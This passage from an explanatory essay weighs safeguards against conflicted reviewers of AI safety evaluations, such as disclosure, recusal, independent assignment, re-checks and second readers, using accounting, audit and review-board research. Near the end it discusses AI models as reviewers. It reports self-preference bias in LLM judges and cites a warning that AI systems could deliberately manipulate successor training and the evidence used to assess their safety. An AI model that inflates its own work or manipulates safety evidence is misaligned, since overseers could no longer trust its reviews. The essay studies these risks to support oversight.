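For the biology evaluation, this weakens the case for replacing A with any colleague. A reviewer who designed none of it but hopes to lead a product team next year may be as lenient as A. The studies do not show which bias is larger, because they used different tasks and scales.

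### Commitment to a failing decision

Research on escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a failing course of action, applies more to research programmes than to evaluations. *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981) describes a cycle in which someone who has suffered a setback can often hope to recover the loss by committing more resources. If this fails, both the loss and the temptation to try again grow. A research director who renews a disappointing programme may be in this position, especially if she proposed it.

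*The Escalation of Commitment to a Failing Course of Action* (Brockner, 1992) reviews evidence that people keep investing in a failing course of action at least partly because they are unwilling to admit that their earlier spending was in vain. Psychologists call this self-justification. If self-justification were the whole explanation, a director who inherited a failing programme would judge it more soberly than the director who started it.

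People can also have good reasons to continue a project they started. The last stage may cost little and produce most of the benefit, so finishing can be sensible even if starting was a mistake. In some experiments, closeness to completion strongly affected people's willingness to continue, while the amount already spent had almost no effect. A company therefore cannot infer bias solely from a director's decision to renew her own programme. It has to ask what the remaining work would cost and is likely to yield.

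*Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) examined commercial lending decisions made outside the laboratory, with real money at stake. Escalation of commitment was weaker when the bank monitored its lenders more closely or gave the decision to somebody else, which is good evidence that the original decision-maker was part of the problem. But some lenders resisted lowering a borrower's risk rating when doing so would have led the bank to intervene, and they escalated their commitment to these borrowers.

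Suppose a company hands the review of an AI evaluation to an outsider whenever the evaluation team rates its own confidence as "low". The team then has a reason to choose "medium". It would be safer to base the handover on something the team does not control, such as a fixed date or the reviewer's past role.

Researchers have found escalation in groups as well as individuals, so a committee that approved a programme may be slow to end it.

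### Three mechanisms

A reviewer can judge her own work too favourably because she wants to defend it, because she reads what she intended into what she built, or because she still lacks the idea that would have prevented the mistake. These causes have different remedies, so it matters which one applies.

Motivated defence has the most evidence behind it. It fits the research on self-justification, the lenders who avoided downgrading their borrowers, and the prediction that a heavily involved chief auditor would be slow to report a breakdown. People may defend their decisions without meaning to. Moore's volunteers were paid for accuracy and still gave biased valuations, which the researchers conclude they believed. It would therefore do little good to warn A about dishonesty, because she would not think the warning applied to her. The natural remedy is to have someone else decide, or to make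 errors less embarrassing to admit.

Memory could mislead A even if she had no wish to defend herself. Suppose she intended the graders to accept any answer with the laboratory steps in the right order, but the written rule requires one exact wording. When she rereads the rule, she may see what she meant instead of the actual wording. After checking, Anthropic corrected its first statement to METR about the pressure that training had put on its model's written reasoning. The original error may have been of this kind, though a misunderstanding between teams would explain it equally well.

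Moore and colleagues suggest a related process, in which people judging a matter again more easily recall the arguments they made in an earlier role. This would favour the old conclusion even if they weren't consciously trying to protect it.

There is less direct evidence that memory makes people lenient, and some evidence points the other way. In *Auditors' memory of internal control information*, experienced auditors who had filled in a questionnaire about a company's controls remembered significantly more than those who had reviewed somebody else's. They remembered more of both the weaknesses and the strengths. But they were recording the controls, so they had no intentions of their own to confuse with the result. A designed her evaluation, so she might remember it in great detail and still misread it.

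This kind of error is easy to remedy. A colleague who was not there can follow the written instructions literally and note where they fail to produce what A describes. D could do much of this without knowing any biology, and that ignorance would help, because D could not fill gaps in the instructions from experience.

Blind spots are harder to deal with. If A never considered that a determined attacker might try a task fifty times, she will not think of it when she reviews the evaluation. She has nothing to defend and her memory is accurate, but the idea is missing. Recusal does not help if her replacement learned the subject from the same people, as B may have done. (A similar problem arises when an AI model checks text that a copy of it wrote.)

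*A Comparison of Judgement, Skills, and Prompting Effects* gives some support to this explanation. Its experiment compared how well participants, including auditors and systems analysts, recalled weaknesses in a system's controls unaided and recognised them from prompts. Prompting had a significant effect in all three groups of participants. People apparently know of more weaknesses than they recall unaided, whether or not they are attached to the system. A list of common flaws from other laboratories may therefore help A more than a promise to be impartial, though it cannot include flaws that nobody has thought of yet.

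The company can get some idea of which mechanism is at work by giving A another team's evaluation that also allows ten attempts per task. If she objects to the number there but not in her own evaluation, she knows enough to see the flaw, but her attachment or her memory is keeping her from seeing it in her own work. If she accepts it in both, she probably has a blind spot, and keeping her off the review will help only if her replacement doesn't share it. She may guess the purpose, so the company should include several other choices in the comparison.

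How long a cooling-off period should last also depends on the mechanism. A's memory of what she intended will probably fade within a year. Her reason to defend the number of attempts will last as long as anyone relies on the risk reports that used it. A blind spot will last until somebody tells her about it. A rule that lets her return after 12 months would therefore deal well with only the first of these. The experiments by Moore and colleagues don't help set the length of the period, because the volunteers gave their partisan and private valuations in a single session.

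### What the former role adds

The study of auditors' memory gives some support to keeping A in the review. An outsider who reads A's protocol will not know which tasks A rejected or which scores surprised the team, a disadvantage like that of the auditors who reviewed someone else's answers. However, the questionnaire experiment tested only whether auditors remembered weaknesses, not whether they would report them.

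We can roughly estimate how much bias the company could tolerate. Suppose an unattached biologist would approve 21 of every 100 doubtful evaluation designs and A would approve 29, the approval rates of the two groups of auditors in Moore's first experiment. D would be a better reviewer than A only if D approved fewer than 29, which is unlikely for somebody who cannot tell whether a laboratory step is missing. Even if A's bias were three times as large, she would approve 45, and D might easily approve more.

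But the outside expert also knows the biology, so choosing A over her would mean approving eight more doubtful designs in every hundred, or 24 more if the bias were three times as large. A company might accept eight to avoid a five-week delay to an ordinary software test, but it probably should not if the test concerned a biological weapon.

These averages also don't show where the errors occur. If Gramling and colleagues are right, A's errors would be mostly in the choice of threshold and number of attempts, so the company might need an outsider only for those two choices.

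Professional experience in reviewing does not necessarily make up for a lack of familiarity with the work. Some people had argued that internal auditors should help to develop computer systems because they were especially good at evaluating controls. *A Comparison of Judgement, Skills, and Prompting Effects* found no consistent difference between the groups it compared. An AI company that replaces A with an experienced auditor gets a reviewer without her stake, but should not expect the auditor to find more of the flaws.

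### From accounting to AI evaluations

The volunteers in Moore's second and third experiments answered newspaper advertisements and campus flyers, and averaged 24 and 22 years old. Their bias was more than one standard deviation, compared with about 0.4 for the professional auditors. This does not prove that training reduces bias, because the volunteers had argued for one side, while the auditors had only read whom they were working for. Still, the volunteers' figure is a poor guide to what an experienced biologist would do.

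Internal auditors are a better match, but they have a professional duty to be objective and learn to recognise threats to their objectivity. Most AI researchers have no such training. They do have habits that may help, such as publishing methods and expecting colleagues to repeat their experiments. It is unclear how far those habits survive inside a company that keeps much of its work secret.

Moore and colleagues deliberately chose accounting problems without a clear answer, and the danger threshold for a biology evaluation is also a matter of judgement. But A has much more at stake than people reading about a fictional company, since her reputation, her colleagues' work and the value of her shares may all depend on the result. The bias could therefore be larger in an AI company than among the auditors.

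Other differences could make the bias smaller in A's case. Participants in an experiment know that a mistake will have no serious consequences, but A knows that an error could help somebody kill people, so she may check her work more thoroughly. She also has weeks to think and can rerun the evaluation with more attempts if she doubts the result, while an auditor given a written case has only the facts in it.

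On balance, the evidence supports a moderate version of the argument for fixed bars. Reviewers probably tend to favour their own decisions, particularly on discretionary points directly connected with their earlier work, and they underestimate how much. But the evidence does not justify treating everyone who once worked on an evaluation as unfit to judge any part of it. Church and Schneider's result is a good reason to keep open the possibility that such people can judge parts of it fairly, and the experiments that disagree with it are too small and too unlike AI work to settle the matter.

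An AI company could study its own reviewers directly by asking several specialists to each design a small evaluation for the same danger, then having each review her own design and a colleague's. An outside panel would decide afterwards which flaws were real. The comparison would measure the net effect of the designers' bias and their knowledge of their own designs, which is what the company needs to know.

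If designers found 40% of the flaws in their own work and colleagues found 80%, about 20 independent judgements from each side would be enough to detect the difference roughly 80% of the time. Detecting a difference as small as 21% against 29% as reliably would take about 450 from each side. A single company could therefore detect a serious bias with few judgements, but would have to pool its results with other companies to measure a slight one.

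## Whether the usual safeguards work

If Reviewer A tends to favour her own decisions, a company can still use her as long as some safeguard reliably corrects for this. Disclosure is the cheapest safeguard, but the evidence on it is among the least encouraging. Results are best when someone other than the people under review chooses the reviewer, pays her and has a sample of her work repeated, though this is more intrusive.

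### Disclosure

Disclosure is meant to let readers allow for a conflict of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued that disclosure can make matters worse, because readers allow for too little bias and advisers feel freer to exaggerate.

Cain describes their experiment in his doctoral dissertation. The researchers had 147 students act as advisers or estimators. Estimators saw six jars of coins, each for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more the more accurately they guessed the value. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and gave the estimators written advice. One group of advisers earned more if the estimator guessed accurately. The other two groups earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and in one of these the estimator read a note disclosing this incentive in large type under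 the advice. All advisers also gave a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | Advisers paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers' private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimators' guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimators' error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

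Disclosure raised the values advisers suggested by $4. Estimators trusted the advice less, but the gap between the advice and their guesses grew by only about $2.50, which was not statistically significant. Their average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, but this was partly luck, because people undervalued the jars and the inflated advice pushed their guesses up. Individual guesses were further from the truth than without disclosure. The two groups with a conflict had only 21 or 22 advisers each.

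Some advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the distrust they expected, which the researchers call strategic exaggeration. Others may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who knew about the conflict, which they call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore later studied both in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Likewise, A might defend ten attempts per task more firmly because she expects the director to discount her opinion, or check her own reasoning less carefully because the director has been warned.

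Even a precise warning may not help the reader. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated figures such as the size of the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up, some that it came from someone trying to push it down, and others that it was random or might be slanted. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. A director who reads A's conclusion first may therefore stay close to it even if the first page explains that A designed the test. It would be better for the director to read the evidence, or another person's assessment, before A's conclusion.

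*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three later experiments in which disclosure did reduce bias under certain conditions. Koch and Schmidt found this effect when recipients learned how good the advice had been and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found it when recipients could penalise bad advice, and Sah found it when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first.

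Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to detect. Advisers often knew a narrow range containing the true value, so advice outside it was plainly a lie. In Church and Kuang's experiment, any recipient who asked for a penalty got one. In medicine and most other work, a bad recommendation may come from bias, bad luck or an honest mistake, and the recipient cannot tell which.

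Cain was defending his own earlier work here, although the article declares no conflicts of interest. Part of the same criticism applies to his coin-jar experiment, since advisers who had disclosed a conflict gave advice about $7 above their own private estimates and must often have known they were exaggerating. But the estimators could not know this, so the point about detection still stands. It also suggests that disclosure could help an AI company where claims can be checked. If A claims that twenty attempts would not change the result, a colleague can run twenty and embarrass her if she is wrong. Her reputation is at little risk if she claims that the tasks resemble the hard steps in making a weapon, because nobody may ever be able to show that she was wrong.

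In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars, and suggested that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The invented company has no such competition, because it has only two or three people who understand the biology evaluation and cannot easily find reviewers elsewhere.

Disclosure can even make advice harder to refuse. Cain and Banker cite experiments in which people felt pressure to follow an adviser who had disclosed a conflict, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when they could decide out of the adviser's sight. So the director should not have to accept or reject A's review while A is in the room.

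However, the estimators could only use the disclosure to adjust a number. A director who learns about A's role can appoint a second reader, narrow A's task or wait for the outside expert. Disclosure is much more useful if it leads to one of these steps than if the company only prints it on the report.

### Whether conflicted reviewers step aside

A recusal rule can only work if people follow it. *Financial relationships between institutional review board members and industry* (2006) surveyed members of US review boards to find out whether they do. It questioned a random sample of 893 members at 100 academic institutions, and about two-thirds replied.

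In the previous year, 78 respondents had seen their board consider a study sponsored by a company they had ties to, or by one of its competitors. Of these, 58% always disclosed the relationship to a board official and 23% never did. Among the 62 voting members in this group, about 65% never voted on such a study, 19% always did, and the rest did so rarely or sometimes. A substantial minority therefore voted despite having a conflict as the researchers defined it, though some may not have thought that a tie to a sponsor's competitor counted.

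About 86% of respondents said they never thought another member's industry ties had improperly affected a decision. They may have been right, but a company should not rely on colleagues to identify everyone who ought to step aside.

In 2014, Vogeli, Applebaum and colleagues repeated the questions at the 115 most research-intensive US medical schools and teaching hospitals (*Industry Relationships Among Academic Institutional Review Board Members*, 2015). The share of conflicted members who said they always disclosed had risen from 55% in 2005 to 80%. (The original article gives a slightly different figure for 2005.) The share of members who felt pressure from their institution or department to approve a study had fallen from 19% to 10%. The share who voted despite a conflict was 35% in 2005 and 25% in 2014, according to The Scientist's *More Transparency in IRB-Industry Ties*, but the fall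 was not statistically significant.

The surveys were probably too small to show whether voting had really become less common. Researchers would need about 330 conflicted voting members in each survey to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 35% to 25%, and the first had 62. Even at the lower figure, one conflicted member in four voted at least occasionally, years after the first survey had drawn attention to the problem.

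One reason may be that boards did not collect the information they needed. In 2009, researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital found that many boards did not require members to disclose their industry ties (Harvard Gazette, 2009). Formal definitions of a conflict of interest also spread slowly. In 2005, 46% of members said their institution had one, and by 2014 the figure was 63%.

An AI company should find recusal easier to enforce in A's case because it can check its own records to see who chose the threshold, whereas a board cannot know about a member's consulting income unless she reports it. Shares and friendships are more like consulting income, so the company has to ask about them.

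The surveys show whether members stepped aside, but not whether doing so improved the boards' decisions. They also leave out interests that a whole board shares, which recusing one member does not address. *Members of the Same Club*, a study based on interviews, describes boards that treat drug companies almost as customers and expect to receive more research if they review it quickly.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

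The strongest evidence on any safeguard comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must have their emissions audited every year. Factories normally choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Of 473 factories, they assigned roughly half at random to a package with four parts:

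- **Assignment.** The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Other factories paid about 24,000 on average, which often did not cover the cost of measuring the pollution.
- **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice.
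- **Bonus.** In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, and the more accurate half earned 52,500.

To measure how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also arranged re-checks at some of the other factories. About 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. Auditors reported 37% of readings as just under the limit, but the re-checks found only 10% in that range. The package cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

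Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. Those firms reported more truthfully at the factories in the package than at the others. The regulator could therefore get more truthful reports by changing the auditors' terms, without having to find more honest auditors.

Factories in the package also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

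The trial cannot show which part of the package mattered most, because every factory in the treatment group got all of it. Testing each part separately would have taken many more factories. Some parts would probably have failed on their own. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known to be lenient would win business even with occasional re-checks. If the fee rose but nobody repeated the readings, auditors could keep the extra money and report as before. If the researchers assigned auditors but left the fee too low, an honest audit would lose money.

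Two non-randomised comparisons give weaker evidence about the separate parts of the package. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories just as the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Audit firms with a recently re-checked client also reported more accurately at factories outside the package, perhaps because they expected checks there too.

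An AI company could copy much of this. A director who has no part in the release, rather than the head of the evaluation team, could choose the reviewer. The company could make sure the reviewer's pay and promotion prospects don't depend on the release, and have other people repeat part of the review. It should repeat a larger share than the 20% in Gujarat. At that rate, if the checks are independent, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance that at least one will be re-checked, but someone who reviews three risk reports a year has only a 49% chance that any of them will be. The company could re-check every report, or sample individual scores within each one.

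Outside reviews could change in the same way. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, which removes the conflict of interest from fees, but the companies still decide whom to invite. A regulator or industry body could keep a list of qualified reviewers, assign one at random to each risk report, and ask another to repeat part of the work. The shortage of reviewers is a serious obstacle, because random assignment makes little difference when only two or three are qualified.

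The comparison with A has limits. Much of the false reporting in Gujarat was probably deliberate, since many auditors apparently did not take all the readings they reported, whereas A may do all the work and still judge her own design too kindly. Her work is also harder to check. Another team can remeasure a factory's waste fairly accurately and rescore an AI model's answers in much the same way, but it cannot measure whether a task resembles a hard laboratory step. Checking that requires a second expert's judgement, and the two experts may disagree without either being biased.

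### Rotation, second readers and appointed opponents

Before the trial, Gujarat already had a rotation rule that limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same factory, and the regulator could ban firms that filed false reports. False readings were common anyway. This suggests that a new auditor may be no stricter than the old one if the same client chooses and pays both. Rotation may still have helped, but the researchers had no comparison group because the limit applied to all the factories.

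Rotation at an AI company could fail for a similar reason. If the company replaces A with C, it gets a reviewer who is less attached to the threshold but reports to the executive who wants the release. Rotation makes more sense for outside evaluators who have worked beside the same team for years. US lawmakers considered compulsory rotation for company auditors in 2002 but did not adopt it, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported it.

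The evidence for second readers is better, since the re-checks in Gujarat were a form of second reading. They had three features that are missing when a colleague reads A's review, finds it convincing and countersigns it. The second team took its own measurements, the auditors did not know which readings it would repeat, and in the second year its results affected the auditors' pay.

There is some evidence that a second reader inside the same organisation can still be useful if she has different incentives. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of a credit rating agency, where the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than a team in the same agency that was closer to the business. The gap between the two teams' judgements also predicted later downgrades. At an AI company, the director should therefore see assessments from both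 the internal reviewer and the more commercially minded colleague, because a disagreement between them may be a warning.

None of these studies tested appointed opponents, but the experiments by Moore and colleagues, in which volunteers came to believe in the side they were given, offer indirect support. If C has to argue that the biology evaluation would miss a dangerous model, she will probably take the evaluation's flaws more seriously. But she may also become as attached to her objections as A is to her threshold, which makes her a poor choice to give the final verdict.

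### AI models as reviewers

AI models could help with the shortage of reviewers because they can read a long risk report in minutes, have some knowledge of biology, and own no shares. But they tend to rate their own output too highly, a bias known as self-preference. Researchers noticed this in early work on models as judges, along with a bias toward long answers and sensitivity to the order in which answers appear.

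A model may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best, so self-preference is easy to overstate. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the scores a model gives its own answers with a reference judgement of their quality. If the reference score is six out of ten and the model gives its answer eight, its self-preference on that answer is two points.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, controlled for quality in another way. They gave 620 questions from practising US doctors to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers, in random order and without names. The researchers then compared how different models ranked the same answer:

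bias = average rank from the seven other models − rank from the model that wrote the answer

If the other models rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is two places. Because all eight models rank the same text, a model that writes good answers isn't counted as biased just for ranking them highly.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other seven did, by an average of 1.22 places. Even models whose answers ranked near the bottom did this. The bias persisted when the researchers removed the scoring criteria, but it was smaller in 200 simulated patient consultations, at between 0.53 and 0.62 places. The true figures could be slightly higher, because one of the other seven models always came from the same developer as the model being ranked and may have shared its preference. However, the measure shows only that a model disagrees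 with the others about its own work, not that the others are right.

Hiding the author's name does not prevent the bias, which appeared when names were already hidden. Revealing them reduced it slightly, by about 0.09 places. Models may recognise their own output without a label. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a self-preference ratio of 1.88 (above 1 means a model favours itself) on programming problems when the model recognised the output as its own.

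Familiarity is another possible explanation. Wataoka and colleagues earlier found that models rated text more highly than people did when the models found it predictable, and a model's own writing is usually predictable to it. But familiarity cannot be the whole cause, because the ratio was still 1.48 for programming and 1.03 for health questions among the most predictable outputs.

How much self-preference matters to an AI company depends on what the model reviews. If a copy of a new model grades that model's answers in a biology evaluation, self-preference would probably raise the score and make the model look more dangerous than it is. That error is wasteful but fairly safe. If the model helped to write the risk report and a copy reviews the draft, the same bias could lead the copy to miss gaps in the argument. A model that estimated how much of its company's research it had done might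 exaggerate its contribution. That would err on the side of caution if the company used the figure as a warning, but it would make the company look better than it should if the figure were shown to investors.

When Claude reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, it had to judge evidence about its own conduct. Experiments with medical and programming questions do not show how well a model does this. Anthropic could test it by planting errors in several assessments, some about Claude and some about other developers' models, and comparing how many Claude catches in each group.

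Self-preference can occur without intent, but deliberate manipulation is also possible. Anthropic, whose policy treats manipulation as a near-term concern, warns that AI systems widely used within AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate both the training of their successors and the evidence used to assess their safety. A model could more easily mislead the company deliberately if the company also relied on it to review that evidence. People should therefore check a sample of the original transcripts themselves, not just the model's summary.

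### Whether a rival's model is more independent

A rival's model would not be reviewing its own output, which avoids the most direct form of the problem. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of models from several developers for this reason. But using a different developer's model does not guarantee an independent judgement. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings that models prefer the output of others from the same developer and favour models that work in similar ways. If the leading models are very similar, a rival's model may be lenient for much the same reasons as the company's own.

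The models may also miss the same things. If no published protocol discusses a certain laboratory step, models from three developers could all miss that A left it out. Three favourable reviews would then be little better evidence than one, despite the apparent agreement. The company can test for this by checking whether the models miss the same planted errors. If they mostly do, using a second model adds very little.

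The other difficulty is secrecy, because using a rival's model through the rival's service would mean sending the biology tasks to a competitor. The company could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, but that model may be weaker. Either model can help D find inconsistencies and missing steps, but a person still has to answer to the board for the conclusion.

### The safeguards compared

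The table matches each safeguard to the causes of bias it addresses, including pressure and familiarity.

| Safeguard | What it addresses | Strength of evidence | Fit to AI review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | No cause directly; it lets others respond | Mixed, mostly from small experiments | Good if it leads to another control, poor alone |
| Recusal | Motivated defence and misleading memory in the person who steps aside | Fair on whether people comply; the surveys did not measure the quality of decisions | Good for past roles that company records show |
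| Independent assignment and pay, with re-checks | Pressure from those under review, and motivated defence | Strong for the package, weak for each part | Good for scores and logs, harder for the realism of tasks |
| Rotation | Familiarity; blind spots if the new reviewer trained elsewhere | Weak; false reports were common in Gujarat despite a three-year limit | Limited by the shortage of specialists |
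| Second reader | Misleading memory; blind spots if the reader knows the subject | Moderate, mainly from the Gujarat re-checks | Good if the reader repeats the work and does not just read it |
| Appointed opponent | Motivated defence | Indirect, from experiments on partisan roles | Promising if the opponent knows the subject and does not decide |
| The company's own AI model | Misleading memory, by checking what the text actually states | Strong evidence of self-preference, but on other tasks | Useful for finding errors, not as an independent reviewer |
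| A rival's AI model | Some blind spots, without direct self-review | Limited; models may favour similar models | Useful as an extra check if the company can protect its secrets |
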